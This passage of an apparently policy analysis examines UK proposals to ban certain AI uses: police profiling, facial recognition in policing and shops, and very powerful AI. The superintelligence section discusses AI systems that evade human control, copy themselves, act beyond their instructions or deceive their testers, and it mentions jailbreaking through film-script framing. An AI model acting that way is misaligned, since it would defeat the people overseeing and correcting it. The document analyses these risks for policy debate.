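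Other campaigners would define profiling by its purpose. Fair Trials' *Automating Injustice* (2021) called for a ban on police, courts and other criminal justice authorities using AI or automated systems to predict or assess anyone's risk of criminal behaviour, arguing that no lesser safeguards would be enough. Open Rights Group's *Tell Andy Burnham to regulate AI* (2026) would also ban AI that makes decisions about people in areas such as asylum, immigration and welfare. A ban by purpose is much harder to evade, because a system would still be banned if someone added a human signature or an extra piece of data.

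The ban would also end the use of OASys scores, or at least of any component that counted as AI. Judges, prison governors and parole boards would still have to decide who was dangerous, using the same police and prison records. Their judgements could be just as biased as the scores and would be harder to audit, because a person cannot be tested on a thousand cases as a scoring tool can. Supporters of the ban therefore need evidence that decisions made without scores are fairer, and the published evaluations of the prison tools do not provide it.

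The case for a ban is stronger where the authorities are not responding to an offence. Prisons have to assess the risk posed by people they already hold, but the police do not have to score people who have not been convicted. Parliament could ban such police scoring while allowing prison scores, subject to prior approval and regular testing. It would still have to decide how to treat benefit claimants, who have usually done nothing wrong either, but whose claims the department has to check somehow.

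## Biometric data and facial recognition

As with profiling, the committee would ban the use of biometric data only when it is "inappropriate". Most of the dispute in the UK is about faces, because a camera can capture them from a distance, without people's consent and possibly without their knowledge.

Organisations use biometric data in three main ways. Verification compares one person with one record, as when a passport gate checks a traveller's face against their passport photo. Identification compares one person with many records to find out who they are. Categorisation sorts people by a trait, such as age or sex, without identifying them. It works much like software that reads emotions from faces.

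Verification is usually the least intrusive use, because the traveller knows about the check and benefits from it, but it can still be inappropriate. In February 2024 the ICO ordered Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, to stop using facial recognition and fingerprints to record the attendance of more than 2,000 employees. The company had not shown why ID cards would be inadequate, and its staff could not realistically refuse. Existing law was enough to stop this use once the regulator investigated.

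### How live facial recognition works

When the police use live facial recognition, they are trying to identify people:

1. Officers compile a watchlist of people they are looking for. Software converts each photo into a template, a list of numbers that describes the face.
2. A camera films passers-by. The software finds each face and converts it into a template in the same way.
3. The software compares that template with every template on the watchlist and gives each pair a similarity score.
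4. If a score reaches a set threshold, the system sends officers an alert with the two pictures.
5. An officer compares the pictures and decides whether to stop the person.

The Metropolitan Police's system deletes the biometric data immediately if there is no match, according to the High Court's *Press Summary* (2026) of a case about the force's policy.

The police choose the threshold. A lower threshold finds more of the people on the watchlist but flags more strangers who resemble them. A longer watchlist also produces more mistakes, because the system compares each passer-by with everyone on it. If a single comparison has a small chance *f* of a false match and the watchlist has *N* people, the chance of a false alert for each passer-by is roughly *N* × *f*.

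The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, found this pattern in 2023 when it tested software used by the Metropolitan Police (the Met) and South Wales Police. At a threshold of 0.6, the software wrongly flagged about 1 person in 60,000 when the watchlist had 1,000 people on it, and about 1 in 6,000 when it had 10,000.

### How often the alerts are wrong

The Met scanned more than 3.5 million faces in 2025 and made 1,010 arrests, according to South East Londoner's *Live facial recognition*. Its commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, said there were 12 false alerts that year, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition*. The table compares these figures with those from two smaller deployments. One was a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, from October 2025 to March 2026, whose figures partly overlap with the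 Met's total. The other was a British Transport Police trial at London railway stations, with figures as of June 2026.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Arrests | False alerts per face | Share of alerts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, 2025 | 3.5 million | 12 | 1,010 | 1 in 290,000 | at most 1.2% |
| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 1 | 173 | 1 in 470,000 | at most 0.6% |
| Railway stations | 330,000 | 1 | 0 | 1 in 330,000 | 100% |

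Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* gives the Croydon figures for faces and false alerts, and Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) gives the station figures. For the Met and Croydon, the last column is based on the assumption that every arrest followed a separate correct alert. The true share is probably lower, because officers do not arrest everyone the system correctly identifies.

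The station cameras were slightly less likely than the Met's to flag an innocent passer-by, but their only alert was wrong. Both can be true because the false alert rate is the number of false alerts divided by the number of people who walk past, while the share of alerts that are wrong also depends on how many wanted people are in the crowd.

Suppose 300,000 people pass a camera that wrongly flags 1 person in 300,000 and recognises nine out of ten wanted people. If the crowd includes 100 wanted people, the police can expect 90 correct alerts and one false one, so about 1% of alerts are wrong. If it includes only one wanted person, slightly more than half of the expected alerts are wrong, even though the software is equally accurate.

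The police have a good reason to use the cameras only where they expect to find wanted people. The station trial continued, and by September it had scanned more than 500,000 faces and cost £320,000. Liang (2026) reports in *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* that there had still been only one false match and that the technology had led directly to no arrests.

### Differences between ethnic groups

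The National Physical Laboratory found no statistically significant difference in false matches between ethnic groups at thresholds of 0.6 or above. The software wrongly flagged significantly more Black people at 0.58 and 0.56. The Met uses 0.64, where the laboratory recorded no false matches.

If facial recognition software is worse at telling apart faces from one group, it gives higher similarity scores to pairs of strangers from that group. A high match threshold rejects nearly all pairs of strangers, whatever their group, but a lower one wrongly matches more pairs from that group than from others.

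The laboratory found much larger differences in the software police use for retrospective searches, which compare a picture from an investigation with stored photographs. The Guardian reported in December 2025 that the false-match rate was 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people. Police leaders had raised the match threshold in 2024 to reduce the disparity, but reversed the change after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The ICO asked the Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, for an urgent explanation.

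It is still unclear whether live cameras are biased, despite their high threshold. The Met counted 10 false alerts in its annual report for September 2024 to September 2025, eight of them involving Black people. The force called this a very small sample and said any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*.

Whether that is right depends on what share of the people passing the cameras were Black. Black people make up about 13.5% of London's population. Even if they made up 40% of passers-by, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among ten false alerts only about 1.2% of the time. The imbalance is therefore unlikely to be due to chance unless around half or more of the passers-by were Black.

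However, the cause might be the watchlist rather than the software. When the software mistakes one person for another, the two usually look alike, so a watchlist with many Black people on it will produce more false alerts for Black passers-by even if the software is equally accurate for everyone. Only changing who goes on the list would fix that.

### The case for police use

The best argument for live facial recognition is that it finds people the police are already looking for, and can check thousands of faces an hour, which an officer with a folder of photographs could not do. In the year covered by the annual report, it led to 962 arrests, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025). More than a quarter of those arrests were of people involved in violence against women and girls. Of the more than 1,400 people the force had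 arrested with the technology by then, over 1,000 had been charged or cautioned.

The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) adds that overall crime in Croydon fell by 10.5% during the pilot compared with the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls fell by 21%. These falls are weaker evidence than the arrests, because comparing one area with its own past cannot separate the cameras' effect from other causes, such as extra officers on the street or a wider fall in crime.

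The Home Office also reports that at the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival police used the technology to stop 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching their conditions. The stops may have protected people, but officers did not arrest the other 79 for a breach. A supporter would call this sensible supervision of a dangerous group, while an opponent could reply that the police had begun using the cameras to check on people as well as to find suspects.

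None of these figures shows how many of those arrests the police would have made anyway. Even so, more than a thousand arrests a year with about a dozen false alerts is a good record, and inaccuracy is no longer a convincing reason to ban the Met's current use outright. As with emotion inference, intrusion is the better objection, because the police check the identities of millions of people they do not suspect of anything.

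### What the courts have decided

In the first major case, Ed Bridges, from Cardiff, challenged South Wales Police because he believed the force had scanned his face at a protest and while he was Christmas shopping. He lost in the High Court in 2019, but the Court of Appeal ruled in his favour in August 2020.

The court in *Bridges* found that the force's rules gave officers too much discretion over whom to put on a watchlist and where to use the cameras, so the interference with private life was not "in accordance with the law", as Article 8 requires. It also found that the force had carried out an inadequate data protection assessment and had not done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. But it rejected the argument that the use of the cameras was disproportionate, so police forces could continue if they wrote better rules.

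The Met introduced a new policy in September 2024, and Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo of Big Brother Watch challenged it. Thompson is a Black community worker who volunteers with young people affected by violence. In February 2024 the system had matched him to his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers questioned him and threatened him with arrest when he refused to give fingerprints. The stop lasted more than 20 minutes even though he showed them several identity documents, according to Big Brother Watch's *Facial recognition fight: support the appeal*. His experience suggests an officer's review is a weak safeguard when the officer trusts the alert more than the person's documents.

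The High Court dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026. The Met's policy allows live facial recognition only at hotspots for crime or missing people, in protective security operations such as those at major events, or where intelligence indicates that a wanted person is likely to be present. It also sets criteria for watchlists and requires a proportionality assessment before each deployment. The judges found that these rules did not allow arbitrary decisions and that they addressed the criticisms in *Bridges*.

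The ruling is narrower than the Met's announcement of a victory might suggest. Thompson and Carlo did not argue that the policy was disproportionate, or that the Met had breached its duty to consider equality. Oswald, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that the judges considered only the legal issues put to them, which concerned the quality of the rules. The court could therefore accept the policy without deciding whether it is proportionate to scan millions of people to make about a thousand arrests.

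The Equality and Human Rights Commission, which enforces equality law in Great Britain, took part in the case. In August 2025 it had called the Met's policy unlawful and said that the system flagged more Black men than expected from their share of London's population. The judges disagreed that the policy was unlawful and did not have to decide whether the disparity amounted to discrimination. After the judgment, Big Brother Watch said that Thompson was seeking to appeal and revealed that the Met had paid him a settlement for the stop. *Bridges* remains binding on the High Court.

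### The government's planned framework

No Act of Parliament deals specifically with facial recognition. The police rely on their general powers, data protection and equality law, the Human Rights Act and their own policies. Big Brother Watch complained in its *BBW Response to Home Office Consultation on Police Use of FRT* (2026) that the technology had spread through police forces and businesses without specific legislation.

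The Home Office consulted on a new legal framework from December 2025 to February 2026. Its response of 4 November, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), promised a law covering the police and other public bodies, and an independent body to oversee them. The independent body could seek a court injunction to stop a force that broke the rules. Police technology would have to pass independent tests for bias, and a statutory code would set standards for its use.

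The government also wants the law to require police use of the technology to be proportionate and "intelligence led", meaning that officers use it only when they believe wanted people could be in the area. How much this would restrict police depends on how specific the intelligence must be. In a city of nine million, wanted people could be in any busy street, so the requirement might rule out almost nothing. If the law required intelligence about a particular person, it would end most hotspot deployments.

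William Webster, the commissioner who oversees police biometrics and surveillance cameras, welcomed the plan but asked how the law would define necessity and proportionality, and whether the new body would have enough resources. On 17 November, the government had still not put the Police Reform Bill, which is to contain the framework, before Parliament, according to the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026). Eight days later, the Home Affairs Committee opened a separate investigation of police technology (*New inquiry*, 2026).

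The framework would permit and regulate facial recognition. It is separate from the Joint Committee on Human Rights' proposed AI Bill, and the Home Office's announcement does not include a list of banned uses. The government had already put £11 million into vans equipped with live facial recognition, so that forces in England and Wales would have three times as many.

### Facial recognition in shops

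Several retailers use a system from the company Facewatch to recognise people whom shops have accused of theft or violence, but who may never have been charged. After an investigation, the ICO decided in 2023 that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in preventing crime, provided it kept to changes such as focusing on repeat and serious offenders. UK law therefore allows private watchlists, subject to data protection rules.

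SmarterArticles' *Facial Recognition in Shops* (2026) gives two examples of what can go wrong. Staff at a Sainsbury's in south London told Warren Rajah to leave after the system produced an alert about someone else. He had to send Facewatch his passport and a photograph to show that he was not on its list. At a B&M in Cardiff, staff accused Byron Long, 66, of stealing £75 worth of goods on an earlier visit, when he had in fact bought a £7 packet of cat treats. Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO on his behalf.

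Facewatch blamed human error in both cases. If so, the software's accuracy is a poor guide to how often shops accuse the wrong person. A system can match every face correctly and still cause harm if a shop puts an innocent customer on the list or an employee approaches the wrong person.

Facewatch plans to alert the police within about four seconds when someone on its list enters a shop, as Stan (2026) reports in *Facewatch will alert UK police in seconds when you're flagged*. A shop's unproven accusation could then lead to a police stop. Tesco will introduce retrospective facial recognition in 3,000 stores, according to Big Brother Watch's *Tesco to use non-live facial recognition in over 3,000 shops* (2026).

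Page (2026) argues in *Two cameras two rules* that new law should extend to businesses because their cameras, like police cameras, scan people in public places. The Home Office has promised a separate legal code for businesses that use facial recognition against crime. A code may reduce mistakes, but shops would still decide whom to accuse unless it also set a standard of evidence and gave customers a quick way to challenge a watchlist entry.

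### The EU's restrictions on police use

Article 5(1)(h) of the EU AI Act prohibits the use of real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces for law enforcement, except where it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

- to search for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation, or for missing people
- to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack
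- to find or identify someone suspected of an offence on a list that includes murder, rape and armed robbery, if the offence carries a maximum sentence of at least four years.

Even then, police may use the technology only to confirm the identity of someone they are specifically looking for. A member state must first pass a law allowing the use, and may set stricter rules. The police must assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system and get approval from a court or an independent authority for each use. In urgent cases they can start without approval if they request it within 24 hours, but they must stop and delete the data if the court or authority refuses. They must also notify the national regulators of each use.

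Suppose the Met put three people on a watchlist in Croydon: a man wanted for rape, a woman wanted for repeated shoplifting, and a registered sex offender whose conditions the police want to check. Under the EU's rules, the police could use facial recognition to look for the man if a court agreed. They could not look for the woman, because shoplifting is not one of the offences listed in the rules, or for the sex offender without evidence of a listed offence or an imminent threat. The EU's ban would forbid the Carnival checks and many hotspot deployments as the Met now runs them, but it would permit a search for a missing child.

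The approval rule might change UK practice as much as the list of crimes would. Police officers authorise the Met's deployments, but under the EU's rules someone outside the force would decide. Liberty recommended a model inspired by the EU's in its response to the Home Office. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* warned against copying the EU model, calling its safeguards vague at best and easy to circumvent in many situations. The rule's effect would depend largely on how closely judges examined each request.

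The EU's ban has large gaps. It does not cover retrospective searches, which the Act treats as high-risk, or a shop that runs its own cameras for its own purposes. It also may not cover the Home Office's use of live facial recognition for administrative immigration enforcement, described in The Dispute Index's *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (2026). The Act defines law enforcement in terms of criminal offences, so an immigration status check might fall outside the ban even though it could lead to someone's removal from the country. The campaign group the3million warned that errors in immigration records could cause the system to flag the wrong people.

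### Scraped photographs and sensitive traits

Article 5(1)(e) bans AI systems that create or expand facial recognition databases through untargeted scraping (automatic bulk copying) of facial images from the internet or CCTV. The ban applies both to companies that supply systems for this purpose and to those who use them, and it has no exception for the police.

Clearview AI is the obvious target. The American company copied billions of photographs from the internet and sold police forces access to its search tool. The ICO fined it about £7.5 million in 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. Clearview argues that its technology does not monitor behaviour, which matters because UK data protection law reaches some foreign companies only if they monitor people in the UK. The company also says the deletion order could end its business, as Burt (2026) reports in *Clearview AI spars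 with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*.

An appeal tribunal sided with the ICO on the main issues in 2025, and Clearview took the case to the Court of Appeal, where a hearing is set for 19 to 21 October 2026. According to Rijo's *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (2026), Privacy International argued that serving foreign police forces does not exempt the company. More than four years after the fine, lawyers were still arguing about whether UK law applied. A ban on scraping could avoid much of that argument if Parliament explicitly extended it to foreign companies that collect UK residents' faces, though enforcing a fine abroad would remain difficult.

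The ban on scraping would probably not affect Facewatch's watchlist or the police's collection of custody photographs, because Facewatch and the police add pictures of particular people. It would apply to a shopping centre that built a searchable database by using AI to collect every visitor's face from its CCTV.

Article 5(1)(g) bans systems that categorise people by using biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. A camera system used to infer from men's faces whether they are gay would be illegal even if nobody knew their names. The ban does not cover labelling or filtering lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so a developer can still label photographs by race to test for bias. The Act also makes an exception for categorising biometric data in law enforcement.

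Age and sex are not on the list, so the ban would permit the station cameras that estimated passengers' age and sex for Network Rail, and software that estimates the age of customers buying alcohol. None of the UK uses described here would clearly break the ban. Its main effect would be to stop companies from introducing products that would break it.

### What "inappropriate use" could add

A UK ban on "inappropriate" biometric use could go further than EU rules on shops, immigration enforcement and retrospective searches. It could also protect particular groups, such as children. Liberty has raised concerns about children on police watchlists, and Parliament could exclude them unless they were missing or in danger.

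A consent test would stop the police from using facial recognition even to find an abducted child. The test makes more sense for shops, where the alternative is usually a security guard. But thieves won't consent to being on a watchlist, so requiring consent would in practice stop shops from using the technology against shoplifting. Parliament would have to decide whether preventing theft justifies scanning every customer.

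The retrospective search software would probably have failed a test based on discriminatory effect, because its false-match rate was more than 100 times higher for Black people than for white people. Live cameras set to a high threshold might pass, unless the regulator also examined who was on the watchlist. Neither test would prevent a state from using accurate, unbiased cameras to follow everyone who attended a protest.

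For that, the law would have to restrict the purposes for which the police can use facial recognition, as the EU does, and require approval from someone outside the police for the uses it still allows. This would be only a partial ban. It would also have to cover retrospective searches, since the police could otherwise record a protest and identify the people in the crowd the next day.

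## Very powerful AI systems and superintelligence

The committee's last item covers very powerful AI systems, such as AGI and superintelligence, that could do enormous harm whatever purpose their makers had in mind. This differs from facial recognition, which a rule about purposes can restrain because the police choose whom to look for. In the wording Rijo quotes, the ban depends on a risk of serious harm, "including the capacity to evade effective human control".

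### Banning a capability

The word "including" makes the capacity to evade control one kind of harm among several. A system could therefore fall under the ban without any tendency to escape, for example if it designed a lethal virus for anyone who asked. The committee did not say how large the risk must be, although almost any powerful system carries some. The word "effective" also matters, because an engineer with an off switch does not have effective control of a system that can copy itself to other computers before anyone presses the switch.

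The phrase "development and provision" also leaves a gap, because a company that built a system abroad and ran it in the UK for its own purposes might be neither developing nor providing it in the UK.

The committee's other bans concern what people do with AI. An employer banned from using a model to score its workers' moods could still use that model to draft letters. A superintelligence that met the committee's conditions would have no lawful use, because the ban would apply to what the system could do. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, defended this approach in a House of Lords debate in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) quotes him as saying, "You cannot regulate the use of something more intelligent than the regulator".

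However, a ban on a capability is harder to enforce than a ban on a use. Investigators can find out whether an employer scored its staff, but they would have to test a system to show that it could evade control, and such a system might also be able to deceive its testers.

### The right to life

The committee justifies this ban by citing "the very serious human rights risks". But it concentrated on rights such as equality and privacy, which are not the main worry about a system that nobody can stop. In December 2025, Sir Desmond Swayne, a Conservative member, raised a more relevant right, the right to life, when he asked two witnesses how much superintelligence worried them, according to the committee's transcript.

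Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the right to life. It restricts killing by the state and obliges the state to take reasonable steps to protect people from others, including private companies. In *Öneryıldız v Turkey* in 2004, the European Court of Human Rights considered a methane explosion at a rubbish tip in Istanbul that had killed 39 people. Experts had warned the authorities about the methane two years earlier. The court found a violation of Article 2 and said that states must regulate dangerous activities, including their licensing and supervision.

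A laboratory that builds something it cannot control is arguably carrying on a dangerous activity, and the government has been warned about the risk. But the Turkish authorities had a report about a known hazard at a particular site, whereas experts disagree widely about how likely a superintelligence is to kill anyone. The court also leaves states considerable freedom to choose how they protect life. Article 2 is therefore a better argument for licensing AI laboratories than for banning superintelligence.

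The case for a ban depends on what happens if control fails. Human extinction would have the greatest possible scale and scope, and no remedy, on the variables that David Leslie described to the committee, and only its probability is in dispute. The committee's system of prior approval might also come too late, because a developer would need it only before supplying or using a system, and a dangerous system could escape during training or testing.

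Parliament could fix that by requiring a licence before training starts. A ban would then be better only if no developer could currently meet any sensible licence condition, such as showing that it could keep the system under control.

### What the inquiry heard

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told the committee that no developer could meet such a condition. He said no AI company had published even a rigorous blog post explaining how it would control superintelligence. When Swayne asked him to rate his concern on a scale of one to ten, he answered "Eleven". He recommended that the UK ban the development of uncontrolled general superintelligence and seek the same ban worldwide. He said development could resume if researchers later found a way to control it indefinitely.

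The other witness that day, Ethan Mollick of the Wharton School at the University of Pennsylvania, put his concern at four or five. He was more sceptical that anyone would build superintelligence and had no way of measuring the risk, but he advised the committee to keep listening to "the 11s". Mollick wanted a fast-moving public body that kept up with the latest models and responded to harms as they appeared.

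In January 2026, Iulian Serban of LawZero told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that developers do not fully understand today's large models and cannot predict what they will do. He thought the models could have catastrophic consequences, including loss of life, if left unchecked. He compared blocking harmful requests to patching an infinitely large roof with duct tape. When a company stops its model from explaining how to build a bomb, he said, users ask for the same instructions as part of a film script, and when the company blocks that request, they find another.

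Serban also described an engineer at a leading company who was told to release a model even though it was failing its tests. He didn't name the company, so the story is weak evidence about the industry, but it illustrates why he distrusts self-regulation. He proposed regular audits rather than a ban. The auditors would be independent experts with full access to the model, its training data and the company's internal processes.

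LawZero itself intends to build a very capable "scientist AI" that would have no goals beyond its instructions. If Parliament banned all AGI, it might outlaw this attempt to make AGI safe. If the ban covered only systems that risked serious harm, LawZero could continue, provided it could show that its design worked.

### Sobel's bill

Alex Sobel, the committee's chair, proposed a much more detailed ban in a private member's bill, which he introduced on 8 September 2026, six days before the committee published its report. Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, drew up the bill. Sobel told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be like "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

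ControlAI's draft *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban superintelligence, which it defines as any AI system that could seriously damage UK security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, government, intelligence services or police.

Waiting for such a system to exist would defeat the purpose, so the draft also restricts steps towards it. Ministers would have to monitor the supply of computing power and name four "precursor skills":

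- hacking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring money or other financial resources
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological weapons.

These count only if the AI can exercise them without meaningful human direction. The draft makes it a crime to develop a superintelligence intentionally or recklessly, or to facilitate its development. Work designed to materially improve a precursor skill counts as facilitation. An individual could go to prison for life, and a company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. The court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

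A UK security firm might train an AI agent to break into its clients' networks so that the clients can fix weaknesses before criminals find them. If the training is meant to make the agent materially better at hacking on its own, the firm's directors could face life imprisonment, even though the agent is far from superintelligent. Under the draft, intending to produce benefits is no defence to the intentional offence. The ban also binds the Crown, so it has no general exception for government agencies.

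The draft separately forbids work towards automated AI research, in which AI systems substantially design or train other AI systems without a person approving each important stage. This is a more direct way to prevent a loss of control, since a system that improves its successors could advance faster than people can check. It would also prohibit much work that falls well short of superintelligence. The committee's recommendation does not mention precursors to superintelligence.

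Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support Sobel's bill. They came from several parties and included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service. They also asked Burnham to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 group of major economies to pursue an international agreement.

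A less specific demand has attracted more support. Sobel wrote that he had joined more than 125 parliamentarians who recognise superintelligence as a security threat and want binding regulation of the most powerful AI. Many of them could presumably accept licensing instead of a ban. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) reports that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to call for restrictions on superintelligence and an international agreement in a Commons debate on 26 October.

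### The government's position

The government said that Sobel's bill was not the right approach, but its view of the danger changed a great deal during 2026. In February, Kanishka Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that international discussion had moved from "abstract, very long-term questions" towards harms people were already experiencing, a shift he called helpful. In October he was still looking for a middle way between "boomerism" and "doomerism", according to Politics Home's *There Is Too Much Westminster 'Doomerism' About Artificial Intelligence, Says AI Minister* (2026).

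Less than two weeks later, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) told MPs that the country must prepare for serious incidents in which AI agents act beyond their instructions. He announced a specialist team to respond to such incidents and said the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess the risks.

Burnham went further on 30 November. In Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he warned that AI might soon improve itself with little or no human involvement, and called this a dangerous tipping point. He said that "humans must always retain control over AI systems" and proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", with four guardrails:

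- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- The public can be confident that AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The prime minister now accepts much of the argument for a ban, including that people could lose control of AI. But his statement does not mention a ban or an AI Bill, and he asks companies to be transparent without saying what would happen if one refused. The principle that humans must "always" retain control implies that a developer should stop if it cannot show that it controls its system, but the statement gives nobody the power to make it stop. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) had identified this gap 12 days earlier.

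### The American bill and the problem of definition

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced a similar bill in the US Congress, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It gives two definitions of superintelligence, and a system would need to meet only one. The table compares the bill with the British proposals.

| Proposal | Systems covered | What it would forbid | Maximum prison sentence |
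|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Committee on Human Rights | Very powerful systems that risk widespread and very serious harm | Development and provision | Not stated in the recommendation |
| ControlAI draft for Sobel | Systems that could seriously damage UK security by defeating or evading the authorities | Development, deployment and operation, and some work on precursors | Life |
| Sanders and Casar | Systems that match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity | Development and deployment, with a pause on advanced AI until a new agency has set rules | 20 years |

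The American bill would ban an AI system that could do any office job as well as an experienced professional, because the system would match human performance across a broad range of tasks. The ban would apply even if the system reliably obeyed its operators and shut down when they told it to. Sobel's bill probably would not ban such a system unless it also threatened the authorities. The committee's wording could support either answer, depending on whether the committee regards every AGI as too risky.

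Sobel's bill would cover a specialised hacking system that can disable police and army communications but cannot write a letter. The system would fail the American test of broad ability, and disabling some communications falls far short of disempowering humanity.

Models that people use every day may already meet the American test of broad ability. Mollick told the committee about GDPval, an OpenAI study in which professionals with an average of 14 years' experience set typical tasks from their own fields. Other experts compared human and AI work without knowing which was which. The best model in the original study won about 48% of comparisons, and by December 2025 a newer one won more than 70%. Companies have released much stronger models since. These tasks do not cover everything people can do, but the American test requires only "a broad range".

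Out-Law points out that the bill has little chance of becoming law soon, because the Trump administration and the Republican majority in Congress favour rapid AI development. *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) describes how the bill would combine the ban with a wider pause.

### The EU's duties on the largest models

Article 5 of the EU AI Act does not ban AGI or superintelligence, but the Act places extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning that their advanced capabilities could cause large-scale harm. It presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 calculations.

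A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as 6 × the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) × the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would need:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 calculations

That is more than three times the threshold. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on the same data would take about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The European Commission can still designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if it is capable enough, and a company can argue that its model above the threshold poses no such risk.

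Companies that supply models with systemic risk must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave, and must assess and reduce the risks. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act's recitals mention loss of control and models that copy themselves among the risks to consider. If a company's measures are inadequate, the Commission can require it to restrict or withdraw the model.

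A superintelligence would therefore be legal in the EU if its developer managed the risks well enough. This approach avoids having to define superintelligence and gives regulators experience with less dangerous models first. But the duties apply to models that companies put on the EU market, so they would probably not cover a model that a laboratory kept entirely to itself, whereas the committee's ban on development would.

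### Objections to a ban

The competing definitions are a serious problem for a criminal law. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires offences to be clear enough for people to foresee what would make them liable, and this matters more when the penalty is life imprisonment. Even Sobel and ControlAI have used two definitions. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes Sobel's earlier proposal to let ministers shut down data centres in an emergency. That proposal defined superintelligence as AI that can compromise national security autonomously, escape human oversight and "upend international stability". The definition in the later bill requires neither autonomy nor any effect on other countries.

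Supporters can answer that laws against other dangerous technologies faced the same difficulty. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans toxic chemicals according to their purpose, because industry needs many of them, and also lists specific chemicals for inspectors to monitor. Sobel's precursor skills are a similar attempt to turn a vague danger into things an inspector can look for. The comparison is also awkward for supporters, because the convention permits dangerous chemicals for peaceful purposes, while a ban on superintelligence would have no such exception.

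Measuring the risk before anyone builds the system is harder still. Even forecasts of ordinary progress have been poor. Mollick told the committee that in 2022 leading forecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and insiders gave it 8%. Two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard in 2025.

Small differences in an estimate can also matter a great deal. If a project had a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone in the UK, the expected number of deaths would be about 69,000, and few people would allow it to go ahead. At 1 in a billion, it would be below one. Nobody can reliably tell which figure is closer to the truth.

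Developers know roughly how much computation they will use before they start training a model, and they can test each model before training a larger one. A regulator could use these estimates and test results to decide when to look closely, but neither can show that the next model will be safe. Supporters of a ban would therefore put the burden of proof on the developer, since Parliament can't reverse a catastrophe the way it can lift an unnecessary ban.

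That argument is much weaker if the work moves to another country. A superintelligence that escaped from a laboratory in California could harm people in Leeds as easily as one built in London. A British ban would stop domestic projects and keep foreign companies from supplying such systems in the UK, but would do little about the danger from systems built elsewhere. It might also drive away researchers whose expertise the government needs.

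For this reason, Yampolskiy and Sobel both want an international agreement as well. A peer urging the UK to take the lead points out in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had said he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in. Hassabis's condition shows why one country's ban would achieve little. But someone has to propose an agreement, and a government that had already accepted limits at home might be more persuasive. The UK could also make its ban take effect only when other major countries adopted one. This would reduce the disadvantage of going first but leave people unprotected in the meantime.

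A ban could also deprive people of new medicines and other discoveries. Yampolskiy replied that developers can get many of these benefits from narrow systems, citing Google DeepMind's Nobel-winning work on predicting protein structures. He suggested distinguishing narrow projects from general ones by their data, because a system for biology might need only DNA data, whereas a general superintelligence needs almost everything. But general models are also useful in science, and a researcher with an unfamiliar problem may not have a narrow tool for it.

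The benefits people would lose under a ban depend on what it covers. A ban on only those systems that nobody could control would take away benefits that people could not have relied on anyway. ControlAI's draft would also stop companies from improving general models' ability to hack, earn money or conduct AI research, so people would start losing benefits much sooner, including those of products that their makers could control.

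## How the list compares with the EU's prohibited practices

The EU's list of forbidden AI practices grew from eight entries to ten on 2 December 2026, as *EU AI Act prohibited practices* sets out. The table pairs each entry with the nearest item on the committee's list. "Undefined" means the answer depends on how Parliament defines "inappropriate".

| Practice forbidden by Article 5 | Committee's nearest item | Committee's wording compared with the EU's |
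|---|---|---|
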